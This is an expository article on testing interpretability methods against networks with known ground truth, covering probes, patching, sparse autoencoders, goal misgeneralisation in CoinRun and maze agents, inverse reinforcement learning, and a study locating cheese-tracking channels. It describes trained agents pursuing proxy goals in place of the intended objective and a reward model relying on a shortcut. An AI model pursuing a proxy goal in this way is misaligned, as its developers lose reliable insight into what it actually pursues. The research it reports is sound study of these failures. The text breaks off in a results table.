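# Using small trained agents with known objectives to validate interpretability methods

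## Why interpretability methods are tested on networks with a known answer

Interpretability is the study of what information a trained neural network represents and how it turns an input into an output. The people who build a network do not know this in advance. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) observes that they specify how the network learns, but training determines what it learns. An interpretability method produces an explanation of the trained network, such as "these units detect walls" or "this agent is heading for the exit". Such an explanation can look convincing and be wrong, and for an ordinary network there is no known answer to check it against. One remedy is to test the method on a network for which the researcher already knows the answer from another source, and see whether the method finds it. Researchers call this independently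 known answer the ground truth.

### Networks and agents

A neural network is a long calculation made of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. Training adjusts the weights over many examples to lower a loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from what the designer wants. After training, the weights stay fixed, but the activations, which are the numbers the units compute, change with each input. Modern language models are transformers, a kind of network that reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). A transformer's layers contain attention heads, which move information between positions in the sequence, and multilayer perceptrons, which transform the information at each position.

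Reinforcement learning trains a network, called an agent, to act. At each step the agent receives an observation, and its policy is the rule that turns the observation into a choice of action. The designer assigns a number, called the reward, to certain events, such as +10 for reaching the exit of a maze. An episode is one run, which ends when the agent succeeds, fails or runs out of time. Training makes actions that led to more reward more likely, so the reward is the training objective. The agent's goal is what it actually pursues after training, which can differ from the training objective.

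### The methods under test

A probe is a small model, often a linear one, that predicts some quantity from a network's activations. The researcher records activations on many inputs, labels each input (for example, by whether there is a wall to the left), fits the probe on part of the data and measures its accuracy on the rest. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it.

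Interchange interventions test whether a network uses the information in its activations. The researcher runs the network on a base input but replaces some of its activations with those it computes on another input, the source. Suppose the exit is on the left in the base maze and on the right in the source maze. If the agent turns right in the base maze after the replacement, the replaced activations probably carry the exit's position to the choice of action. The size of the effect is *M*(normal run) − *M*(run with replacement), where *M* is some measure of the output, such as the probability of going left. The literature also calls this resampling or activation patching, although patching also includes replacing activations with zeros or averages.

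Steering changes a network's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations or setting some of them by hand. The vector is often the difference between the average activations on two contrasting sets of inputs.

Circuit discovery treats the network as a graph of components and connections and searches for a circuit, a small part of the graph that carries out a given computation. One automatic procedure works backwards from the output, replaces what each connection carries with its value on another input, and drops the connection if the output hardly changes. Researchers then measure the circuit's faithfulness, which is how little the outputs change when they replace everything outside the circuit. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains only 60–80% of the variance in behaviour.

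Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) address a different obstacle. A single unit often responds to several unrelated things, apparently because networks represent more variables than they have units. Researchers call such a variable a feature and often picture it as a direction in the space of activations. An SAE learns a large set of directions *d*₁, *d*₂, … and rewrites each vector of activations *x* as a sum

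*x* ≈ *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + …

in which nearly all the coefficients *z* are zero. In its standard form, training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the size of the coefficients. The hope is that the learned directions match the network's own features, but nothing in the loss checks that they do.

### How a convincing explanation can be wrong

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found regions of its brain that predicted the emotional content. They had left out a standard statistical correction. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes similar results for neural networks. In the paper's own demonstration, a language model with random weights, which had therefore learned nothing, processed 300 sentences from film reviews. Some of its activations correlated with whether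 the review was positive at the usual level of significance, and a simple probe could predict the sentiment with some accuracy. The statistical correction removes these correlations. Other cases are harder to catch because the effect is large compared with chance and looks small only when compared with the same effect in a random network.

Intervening on the network gives better evidence than correlation, but it can also mislead. Networks often contain several pathways that can each produce the same behaviour. When an analyst removes one, another compensates, so the analyst may conclude that the missing part did nothing. In toy models small enough to search exhaustively, many incompatible circuits can pass the same tests. *Position* (2026), a paper on the hidden assumptions behind causal claims in the field, adds that patching may have its effect through a pathway that is normally dormant.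 Similarly, successful steering shows that a direction affects behaviour, but doesn't establish whether the network uses that direction as a unit.

Better checks alone do not solve this problem. A protocol for checking circuits is useful only if it can tell true circuits from false ones, and Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *INTERPBENCH* that nobody can show it does so without some true circuits to test it on.

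### The microprocessor study

Neuroscientists have the same problem with brains. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) therefore analysed a chip that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502 processor of the Apple I and the Commodore 64, as if it were a brain. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip and reconstructed the wiring of its 3,510 transistors accurately enough for a simulation to run old video games. Jonas and Kording used three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours".

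Textbooks explain how the processor works, so the right answer is known. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and then either moves numbers between small stores called registers or sends them to a unit that does arithmetic. It then fetches the next instruction. Jonas and Kording asked whether the standard methods would lead anyone to that description.

The researchers first damaged the chip by forcing one transistor at a time permanently on, then checked whether each of three games still drew its first frame. All three games failed for 1,560 transistors, two failed for 200, and exactly one failed for 186. Those 186 transistors are parts of adders and similar elementary circuits, not components specific to a game such as Donkey Kong. Whether a game fails when a transistor is damaged is at best indirect evidence of what that transistor does.

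Recording single transistors worked no better. A few switched at a rate that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel displayed. In a brain, this would suggest that they encode brightness, but none of the five examples shown has a direct role in the pixel's brightness. An analysis of which regions of the chip predict activity in others identified some real connections, such as the registers' influence on the accumulator (the register that holds arithmetic results). But it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers during Pitfall, and it reported communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently.

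The most instructive case in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* may be non-negative matrix factorisation, the tested method closest to a sparse autoencoder (SAE). It rewrites the activity of all the chip's transistors as a sum of a few components. The paper compared six such components with 25 signals whose purpose was known. Some components tracked the chip's clock, and one tracked the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These findings are correct, but they explain almost nothing about how the chip processes instructions, even though the number of components was chosen by hand to make the results as interpretable as possible.

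It is unclear how far these results carry over to other systems. The recordings cover only ten simulated seconds of each game starting up, and a game mixes many computations. Jonas and Kording think the damage experiments would have told them more if the chip had repeated one operation at every step. They also based their verdict on their own comparison with the textbook, without a score. Because a processor is not much like a brain or a neural network, Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, prefers artificial networks as the test bed. Their units, like neurons, sum weighted inputs and work in parallel, and an experimenter can observe and alter every unit.

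### Three grades of ground truth

Researchers know less about how a trained network works than about how a chip works, so they have a less complete answer to check an interpretability method against. How much less complete depends on how they obtained the network.

At one extreme, the researcher writes the mechanism into the weights. A compiler called Tracr does this for transformers. For example, it can take a short program that counts how often a letter has occurred so far and output weights that execute it. Because the role of every component is known, researchers can list exactly which parts a method missed and which it wrongly included. But these results don't establish how the method would perform on a network that learned its task. Most of the weights and activations in Tracr's output are zero, as Gupta and colleagues note, and no two features share the same units. A method could therefore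 succeed because the compiled network is unusually simple in structure, or fail because it is so unlike a trained one.

A researcher can instead train a chosen mechanism into the network and check that it is there. Gupta and colleagues did so with a task in which a transformer must complete a sentence like "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a bag to". Their chosen circuit finds the name that occurs twice, suppresses it and raises the probability of the other names. They trained particular layers to carry out particular steps, and used interchange interventions to test whether the layers did so. The resulting weights look much more like those of ordinary networks, and the intended mechanism is still specific enough to score a proposed circuit against. But the check covers only the inputs that the researchers tried, and components outside the intended circuit can contribute to the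 output even when the network's answers are all correct. The training is also unusual, so the network may still be unrealistic in some ways.

In the weakest of the three grades, the researcher specifies only the training objective. For example, an agent earns reward for reaching the exit of a maze, but nobody decides how it should find the way. Of the three, this is the closest to how developers make real systems. The researcher can test some of a method's predictions, such as that the agent will turn left in a maze it has never seen, by running the agent in that maze. But this doesn't show whether a proposed circuit is the right one, and the reward alone doesn't show what goal the agent learned. If the exit was always in the top right corner during training, the agent may have learned to go to the corner. This would be a case of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays competent in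 new situations but pursues something other than the training objective.

Lindsay argues that more ground truth is not always better, because an analyst who knows the answer may steer the analysis towards it without noticing and then credit the method. Simple hand-made test cases also favour methods that find the simple mechanisms people already expect. Lindsay would therefore test methods on trained networks that nobody understands, and count a method as successful when its explanation makes predictions that later experiments confirm. The worry about bias seems right, but the remedy is less convincing, since two incompatible explanations can both survive the same follow-up experiments, and a known mechanism would show which one is wrong. Blind testing would remove much of the bias by hiding the known answer from the analyst, while keeping it available to check the explanation.

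### The steps of a test

The first step in testing an interpretability method is to specify the ground truth in the same terms as the method's output. A list of attention heads, for example, can't be used to score a method that returns directions.

The next step is verification, preferably with a different kind of evidence from the kind the interpretability method uses. To verify a mechanism trained into a network, Gupta and colleagues required 100% agreement between the network and the intended algorithm under interchange interventions on a validation set. This standard is strict, but many circuit discovery methods also replace activations, so they share some assumptions with the check. When only the training objective is known, verification means watching the agent in altered environments until its goal is clear.

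The people who apply the method should not know the answer, and they should choose the method's settings (the threshold for dropping a connection, the number of components) before they see a score.

When the answer is known, researchers can score a method's output against the ground truth instead of a proxy. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) show in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* how much the two scores can differ. They trained four types of SAE on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, some far more frequent than others. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them the most frequent ones.

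Finally, a score needs baselines. One is the same method applied to a network of the same architecture with random weights. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, 20 random networks are enough to bring the smallest attainable p-value to 1/21, below the customary 0.05. Another baseline randomizes part of the method instead of the network. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on a real language model while holding some of the SAEs' weights at or near random values. These SAEs scored 0.87 on an automated rating of interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. It is also useful to have a baseline at the top of the scale. Alongside SAEs with random weights or shuffled directions, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) includes a perfect oracle that uses the true features and their exact activations. If a benchmark doesn't score the oracle well above the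 shuffled SAE, the benchmark is flawed and its scores for real methods mean little.

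## Designing the environment and finding out what the agent pursues

An agent rewarded for reaching the exit of a maze may have learned to go to a corner instead, so researchers can't assume that the reward is the agent's objective when they score an interpretability method. They first have to establish from the agent's behaviour what it pursues.

### Agents that learned a different goal

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation in trained agents. The researchers adapted games from Procgen, a suite that generates levels automatically so that an agent can't succeed by memorising a few of them. They trained each agent on 100,000 levels and then tested it on levels in which they had changed one thing.

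| Environment and reward | Training levels | Test levels | What the agent did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CoinRun, a platform game: reach the coin | Coin always at the right-hand end | Coin anywhere | Ran to the right-hand end, usually ignoring the coin |
| Maze I: reach the cheese | Cheese always in the upper right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the upper right corner |
| Maze II: reach a yellow diagonal line | Line anywhere | A yellow gem and a red line | Chose the gem 89% of the time (102 episodes) |
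| Keys and chests: open chests, using one key each | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

All four agents kept their skills. The CoinRun agent still got past enemies and obstacles on its way to the end of the level. In the keys-and-chests test, only half the keys were useful, and collecting the rest delayed the remaining reward. Occasionally that agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in the inventory display at the top of the screen. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn such proxy goals when the proxies are simpler than the intended goal or the agents achieve them more often.

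An agent that earns little reward in a changed level might also just be lost. To separate the two cases, Langosco and colleagues compare how probable the observed path τ is under two hypotheses. Either some goal *R* produced it, or a fixed rule *d* for reacting to the surroundings did, with no goal at all:

*p*(τ | agent) = Σ *p*(τ | *R*) η(*R*), summed over possible goals

*p*(τ | device) = Σ *p*(τ | *d*) η(*d*), summed over possible rules

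where η is the prior weight of each goal or rule. Goal misgeneralisation then means low reward together with a higher probability, on average, under the first hypothesis. The researchers computed both sums for artificial paths in a 20×20 grid. Paths that led efficiently to the goal's old position were goal-directed with probability 0.9999. Random wandering that sometimes joined a memorised route scored 0.07. For a game as large as CoinRun the sums are intractable, so there the judgement that an agent is competent rests on watching it play.

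A raw success rate can wrongly suggest that an agent has partly learned the intended goal. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the *CoinRun* experiment, and their agent collected the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A script that picked at random among three rightward moves collected it in 55.50%, because the coin often lies on the way. Skill at avoiding monsters and dead ends could account for the difference. In one level, the trained agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in view behind it. Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, the rate at which an agent that couldn't see the coin would hit it by accident. Their agent missed the coin less often than such an agent would, so "goes right and ignores the coin" is a good description of it but probably not a perfect one.

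It can also be unclear which part of the network a goal belongs to. In these agents, shared layers feed two outputs, an actor that chooses the action and a critic that estimates the reward still to come and guides the actor's training. On 950 images from CoinRun, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a coin made no discernible difference. Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable. The agent went through it and kept moving right in all 114 cases, while the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall. So the actor's goal is "right" and the critic's is "the wall". A probe on the shared layers might pick up either, and a method that returns "the wall" would be correct about the critic but wrong about the actor.

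### Levels that separate candidate goals

The permeable wall was informative because "go right" and "go to the wall" lead to the same behaviour when the wall is solid. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, define precisely when a level distinguishes a proxy goal from the true goal. A level distinguishes the two by a margin *C* if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than *C* short of the best possible return under the true goal. It does not distinguish them if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal.

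A designer can therefore list every goal that would have earned the reward in training and, for each pair, build a level in which the two goals require different actions. Everything else should stay as it was in training, so that a loss of skill isn't mistaken for a different goal. Moving an object doesn't always separate two goals. If the cheese lies on the only path to the corner, an agent heading for the corner reaches the cheese too. Langosco and colleagues excluded such cases from their 89% figure, because in some mazes the agent had to pass through the red line to reach the yellow gem.

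The share of separating levels also matters during training. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese and 0 otherwise, and the cheese is in the corner in 95% of mazes and somewhere off the route to the corner in the other 5%. An agent that always goes to the cheese averages 1.00, and one that always goes to the corner averages 0.95. Their rewards differ only in the 5% of mazes with the cheese off the route, so only those mazes give training any signal in favour of the cheese. If training stops once the agent is within 0.05 of the best possible score, it can stop at the corner-seeking agent, whose score falls to 0 when every maze has its cheese off the route.

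Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version. They assume that returns lie between 0 and 1 and that training finds some policy within ε of the optimum. If α, the share of distinguishing levels in training, is at most ε, training may find a policy that pursues the proxy optimally. The theorem shows only that this outcome is possible, because the network and the training algorithm also influence which goal the agent learns.

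They then measured how rare the distinguishing levels can be in practice, using three gridworlds and values of α from 0.001% to 10%. With standard training, which draws levels from a fixed distribution, the agent misgeneralised in two of the environments until about 10% of levels distinguished the goals. These were a maze with cheese usually in the corner and a version of keys and chests. In the third, where the proxy was a dish that usually held the cheese, 1% was enough to prevent this.

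The amount of variation needed in training also depends on the environment, so a designer can't take a safe percentage from one environment and apply it to another. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly improved generalization. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) instead spread the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level, and the agent then went to coins anywhere. But when Langosco and colleagues spread the cheese over a growing region of the maze's upper right corner, the agent kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

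Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested training methods that choose levels by regret, the gap between the best possible return on a level and the return the agent gets. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret only on levels where the cheese is away from the corner, so these methods select more of those levels. Their most flexible method was robust at every non-zero α tested when they calculated the best possible return exactly, but it did worse on keys and chests than standard training when they estimated regret from experience. Someone building a test agent can use regret-based selection to make the intended goal more likely, or keep levels that separate the two goals rare to obtain an agent with an unintended one.

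In both cases the result needs checking, and the check does not always give a yes-or-no answer. For one maze layout, Abdel Sadek and colleagues placed the cheese in each of 122 positions and recorded the return. As α rose, the agent succeeded at more of them. When an agent succeeds at only some positions, neither "cheese" nor "corner" is an accurate label, and a map of its returns by position describes it better.

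### Measuring preferences between many objects

Brown and Young (2026) made this kind of measurement on a large scale in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. Their agents move through random 8×8 mazes in which each cell is a wall with probability 0.2. Reaching the goal object gives a reward of +1 and ends the episode. Each step that doesn't reach it gives a reward of −0.1, and the episode ends after at most 200 steps. The object is a cross, diamond, plus or ring in black, red or blue, which gives 12 possible goals.

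The researchers trained one agent on each goal for 3 million steps. They then trained eight copies of each agent on a second goal, one copy for each of the eight red and black objects. This added 96 two-stage agents, for a total of 108. They left out blue second goals because blue and red play symmetrical roles in the input. They trained another 190 agents with a distractor, an object that had no effect on the reward, in at least some of the mazes, which brought the total to 298.

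For the test, Brown and Young added green and two new shapes, which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with each pair, and the researchers recorded how often it reached one object first, the other first, or neither. The objects' positions are random, so distance should not favour either one on average.

Nothing in training rewards consistent choices between unfamiliar objects, so the first question was whether the agents had preferences at all. Brown and Young used the Elo system from chess. Each object *A* gets one score *V*ₐ for a given agent, and the probability that the agent chooses *A* over *B* is

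*P*(*A* over *B*) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(*V*ₐ − *V*ᵦ)/400)).

They fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs. In the remaining quarter, the scores correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of pairs, excluding near-ties in which the two rates differed by less than 10 percentage points. No such set of scores could represent an agent that preferred crosses to rings, rings to diamonds and diamonds to crosses. Including "neither object" as a competitor also fixes a zero point, so a score shows whether an agent pursues an object at all as well as how the object ranks.

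Averaged over agents, shape influenced choices more than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect and black, the colour of the walls, the weakest. But this pattern did not hold for every agent. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, whereas the agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. This variation helps make sense of Maze II, in which Langosco and colleagues' agent chose colour over shape. The two experiments used different networks, objects and games, and neither supports a general rule about whether agents prefer shape or colour, so researchers have to measure the preference in the agent they are studying.

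Early goals also persisted. An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a cross still pursued blue things and diamonds, although the second stage rewarded neither. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent's preference for that feature grew stronger and blocked it from learning to value the new feature. For example, training an agent on a red cross after a red diamond mostly increased how much it valued red, and it valued crosses much less than an agent trained on the red cross alone. Reversing the order of two such goals could change the final preferences considerably. Labeling an agent by its last training objective would leave out both the earlier preferences and the effects of training order.

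### Predicting the preferences from the training history

Brown and Young also built a model called latent policy gradients that predicts an agent's preferences from the list of goals it trained on. The model simulates training with ten numbers in place of the network's 4.8 million weights.

1. Describe each object by a vector φ that marks which of ten features (four colours and six shapes) it has.
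2. Give the object the value *v* = φ · *Sw*. The ten latent variables *w* represent the agent's current preferences. The matrix *S* is the same for all agents and sets how fast each feature gains value and how much training on one feature affects another. The modelled agent reaches a lone object with probability σ(*v*) = *e*^*v* / (1 + *e*^*v*).
3. Simulate each training stage by changing *w* in small steps that increase *J* = σ(*v*) + τ*h*(σ(*v*)), where *v* is now the value of the training goal. The entropy *h* is largest when the probability is one half, so the constant τ keeps the modelled agent from becoming perfect. A second stage starts from the *w* that the first stage produced.
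4. Compare the predicted choices with the real agents' choices and adjust *S*, τ and the common starting value of *w*, 57 numbers in all, to reduce the mismatch.

Without a distractor, the gradient in the third step is

∇*J* = (1 − τ*v*) σ(*v*)(1 − σ(*v*)) *S*ᵀφ.

Every update therefore moves *w* along the single direction *S*ᵀφ, and the updates stop when *v* reaches 1/τ. This explains both effects of training history. A second goal changes *w* only along its own direction and leaves the rest of the earlier preferences in place. If the second goal shares a feature with the first, its value usually starts partway to 1/τ, so the updates stop sooner and add less value to the goal's new feature. Psychologists call a similar effect in animal conditioning "blocking".

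The fitted matrix also reproduces the reversal between shape and colour. The diagonal of *SS*ᵀ measures how strongly each feature drives generalisation. Its entries are 8.9 for crosses, 6.1 for both rings and pluses, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamonds and 1.6 for black. Red is weaker than a cross but stronger than a diamond, as in the two agents trained on red objects.

Brown and Young measure accuracy with the KL divergence between predicted and observed choices, which is zero for a perfect prediction. On training histories left out of the fitting, the model's divergence was 0.153, against 0.368 for uniform guessing. Scores fitted directly to each agent's own behaviour reach a divergence of 0.092, so the model could still improve. A model fitted only to single-stage agents had a divergence of 0.185 on two-stage agents. Ignoring the order of the stages made little difference (0.155),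 but ignoring everything before the last stage raised the divergence to 0.207.

The model correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.71% of pairs when the prediction included the option of reaching neither, and in 79.03% when it covered only the two objects. Both percentages are for the agents the model was fitted to. Each agent was trained with a single random seed, and all used the same architecture and training algorithm, so the fitted strengths may not carry over to other networks.

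### A network trained on the reward itself

In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) tested whether the uncertainty disappears when a network learns the reward directly instead of learning to act. They used a gridworld where an agent earns 1 for reaching and covering a goal block and 0 otherwise. The block is in the top left or bottom right corner, at random. They trained a network to predict the true reward from images of the grid before and after each move. The training labels were exact, without the noise of human judgements.

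To compute the true reward, a program finds the goal in the first image and checks whether the agent covers it in the second. But when the researchers measured how sensitive the network's output was to each pixel, they found that it was sensitive almost entirely to the second image. They guessed that the network was using a shortcut. An agent that reaches the goal hides it, so the network could output 0 if a goal block was visible in the second image and 1 if none was.

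They tested the guess with images that never occurred in training. With no goal block anywhere, the network's output was close to 1 when the true reward was 0. With two goal blocks and the agent on one of them, the output was close to 0 when the true reward was 1. With many blocks, it was a large negative number. So a researcher who scored a method against the reward code would have marked the answer "detects visible goal blocks" wrong, even though it correctly described this network.

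Michaud and colleagues then used the network's output as the reward for training new agents, including in a version of the grid with goals in both corners. In that version the outputs were wrong nearly everywhere, at about 0 on reaching a goal and slightly negative otherwise. Yet the agents did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward, because reaching a goal still gave a higher output than not reaching one. Michaud and colleagues point out that agents trained on the two rewards would behave differently if the grid contained an object that removed all the goal blocks, since the learned reward would lead an agent to that object. Without such an object, the two reward functions produce nearly the same behaviour, and watching the agents would not reveal which one had trained them.

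### What behaviour can identify

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, the study of how to infer a reward from an agent's behaviour, have worked out how much of this ambiguity can be removed. Amin and Singh (2016) divide it into two kinds in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

Representational ambiguity is permanent. Multiplying every state's reward by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, does not change which behaviour is best, so rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) for four states are equivalent to (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1). A reward that is the same everywhere makes all behaviour optimal, so no observation can rule it out. Amin and Singh call two rewards behaviourally equivalent if they have the same optimal policies in every possible environment on the same states. They argue that treating such rewards as one loses nothing.

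Experimental ambiguity arises when the agent has not yet faced a choice that would distinguish between two possible reward functions. In one example, an agent in a grid always takes the shortest path to a square *x*. Only *x* may be rewarding, or a square *y* on one of the shortest paths may also carry a smaller reward. The researcher moves the walls to test this. In one new layout, *x* is 11 steps away and *y* is 4, and the agent goes to *y* and stays there, which shows that *y* is rewarding. The choice also sets a minimum for *y*'s reward relative to *x*'s. If a reward *k* steps away counts for γ^*k* of its value, then γ⁴*R*(*y*) ≥ γ¹¹*R*(*x*), so *R*(*y*) ≥ γ⁷*R*(*x*).

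The choice of layouts greatly affects how accurately one can infer what an agent values. Amin and Singh simulated an agent in 10×10 mazes with one square worth 10 and five worth 1, and tried to recover these values by adding and removing walls. With a single maze, the best of many attempts left an error above 5. After 25 mazes chosen at random, the error was 0.97. It fell to 0.27 when they chose each maze to rule out as many of the remaining candidate rewards as possible. The same approach should help with trained agents, though unlike the simulated agent, they don't act optimally.

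Amin and Singh attach rewards to states. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, let the reward depend on the move from state *s* to state *s*′, which allows more ambiguity. For any function Φ of the state, the reward

*R*′(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

leads to the same optimal behaviour as *R*. When one adds up the discounted rewards along a path, each Φ term cancels with the next, and only −Φ(*s*₀) remains, where *s*₀ is the starting state. The agent's actions can't affect that term.

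How much else is ambiguous depends on how the agent makes mistakes. A perfectly optimal agent's choices show only which actions are best. If the agent chooses worse actions less often, at rates that follow the Elo formula, its choices also show how much worse those actions are. Skalse and colleagues show that in a fixed environment, the behavior of such an agent determines the reward except for the Φ terms and changes that leave the expected reward of every action the same. In states that an optimal agent never visits, the reward could be almost anything that doesn't make leaving the usual route worthwhile. These results assume unlimited data and a correct model of the agent's mistakes, since a researcher with a wrong model may interpret mistakes as preferences.

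Observing the agent in more than one environment can help identify its reward. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) proves that in a single environment, for any value function (the expected future reward from each state), there is a reward that fits both it and the observed policy. Under certain conditions, two sufficiently different environments can determine the reward up to a constant. According to *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022), two environments fail to do this when one set of Φ terms in the first and another set in the second turn the original reward into the same new reward.

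### What to score a method against

So the label for a trained agent should probably be the set of all goals that predict its behaviour equally well on a stated collection of levels. For the CoinRun actor, that set includes "go right" and excludes "reach the coin" and "stop at the wall". If a method returns numerical rewards, the researcher should remove differences of scale and offset before comparing them. If it returns a goal that no test level distinguishes from those in the set, the result should not count for or against the method until someone builds a level that does.

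For agents like Brown and Young's, the measured preferences can serve as the label. Elo scores measured on an agent's other choices predict about 90% of its held-out choices, so a method that reached 90% by examining the network would do about as well as direct measurement. The training history alone predicts about 79% of them. A method that examines the weights and activations but doesn't beat 79% has shown little about the network beyond what the list of training goals already showed.

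Two networks with the same preferences over all 276 pairs could still represent "red" quite differently, so researchers studying a maze agent's goal have also had to intervene on its internals.

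## Locating and editing a goal in a maze-solving agent

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for a goal inside one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents and tried to redirect the agent by editing that goal. They predicted the agent's choices, found activations that might carry the goal, tested them with interchange interventions and then changed them by hand. Nobody knew the network's real mechanism in advance, so the researchers could check their findings only against the agent's behavior.

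### The agent and its network

Langosco and colleagues had trained 15 maze agents that differ in where the cheese appeared during training, from only the top-right square to anywhere in the top-right 15×15 squares. Mini and colleagues mostly studied the agent trained with cheese in the top-right 5×5 squares. This agent starts in the bottom left corner, sees the whole maze as a 64×64-pixel image and has no memory of earlier steps. The mazes have no loops, so exactly one shortest path connects any two squares.

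The network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. A convolutional layer slides small filters across an image and computes how well each patch matches each filter. The results for one filter form a grid called a channel. The grid keeps the layout of the image, so a number near the top left of the grid depends on what is near the top left of the maze. Most of the experiments concern one layer about halfway through the network. This layer has 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid, for a total of 32,768 numbers, called activations.

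### What the agent does at a fork

This agent can't have learned simply to go to the top-right corner, because in training the cheese was usually a few steps away from that corner. When the cheese is somewhere else, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top right. In a few mazes the agent ends up at neither.

Mini and colleagues wanted to know whether the layout of the maze determines if the agent goes to the cheese or the corner. They ran the agent in 10,000 random mazes and kept the 5,239 in which the cheese was outside the training region and the routes to the cheese and the corner separate at some point, which they call the decision square. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes, so always guessing "cheese" would be 71.4% accurate.

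They then tried to predict the outcome from 11 measurements of the maze, mostly distances. Six of them beat that baseline on their own. When the researchers put all six into one logistic regression and refitted it on 2,000 random splits of the data, only three kept the same sign throughout:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
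- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

Increasing any of the three distances makes the agent less likely to go to the cheese. Together, the distances predict whether it goes there with 82.4% accuracy.

The distance from the cheese to the corner contributes most to the regression's accuracy, which falls to 75.9% without it. Leaving out either the number of steps to the cheese or the straight-line distance to it lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point. These two are strongly correlated (0.886), so their effects are hard to separate. The distinction matters because an agent whose only goal was to get its reward soon would respond to steps and ignore straight-line distance. Mini and colleagues conclude that visual closeness to the cheese activates the goal of reaching it, but the evidence for this is fairly weak. When they fitted the same regression to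 13 of the agents, the coefficient for straight-line distance to the cheese was zero for three of them and had the opposite sign for a fourth. The evidence for an effect of steps is stronger, since lengthening the path to the cheese in a maze while keeping the straight-line distances the same made the agent far less likely to go there.

The right label for this agent's goal is therefore closer to a rule for when it pursues the cheese and when it pursues the corner. The three distances give only part of that rule.

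### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

To find where the network represents the cheese, the researchers moved the cheese around a maze and watched the channels. The positive activations in channel 55 of the middle layer moved with the cheese. They looked through the other channels and found ten more whose activations did the same. They judged this by eye, without a threshold or an estimate of how many channels they missed or wrongly included.

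In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Trim and Grayston (2024) show that findings depend heavily on the method of analysis. They viewed the channels of the first convolutional layer one at a time and found responses to walls, paths and corners, but no channel that singled out the cheese. They found none in a later convolutional layer either, and suggested that the network might ignore the cheese at that stage because the cheese always appeared in a similar place during training.

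They also tried a second method on the first layer, treating the 64 numbers at each position, one from each channel, as a single point and grouping similar points. The groups corresponded to the mouse, the cheese, straight paths and corners. So the first layer does distinguish the cheese from everything else, though no single channel visibly does.

But in the layer that contains channel 55, clustering worked less well than looking at single channels, which is how Mini and colleagues had found a representation of the cheese there. Clustering put most positions into one large group and each of the rest in a group of its own, and Trim and Grayston couldn't interpret the result.

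### Copying the channels from another maze

A channel can track the cheese's position without influencing where the agent goes. Mini and colleagues therefore tested whether the 11 channels affect the agent's actions only by conveying that position. If so, replacing their activations with those from a different maze should not change the agent's behavior as long as the cheese is in the same place in both. If the cheese is somewhere else in the second maze, the agent should act as though the cheese were at that location in the first.

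They tried this in 200 mazes and checked whether the agent's most likely action at the decision square changed. It changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place and in 11% when it was in the same place. The 40% is hard to interpret alone because many cheese positions call for the same move at the decision square, so even a perfect set of channels would score well below 100%. The 11% is more informative because it should be zero under the hypothesis. The channels must also carry something else that affects the agent's choice.

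In a second experiment, the researchers compared the 11 channels with a control set of 11 randomly chosen ones. For 30 mazes, they measured how much the probabilities of the agent's actions changed on average over all squares.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 randomly chosen other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

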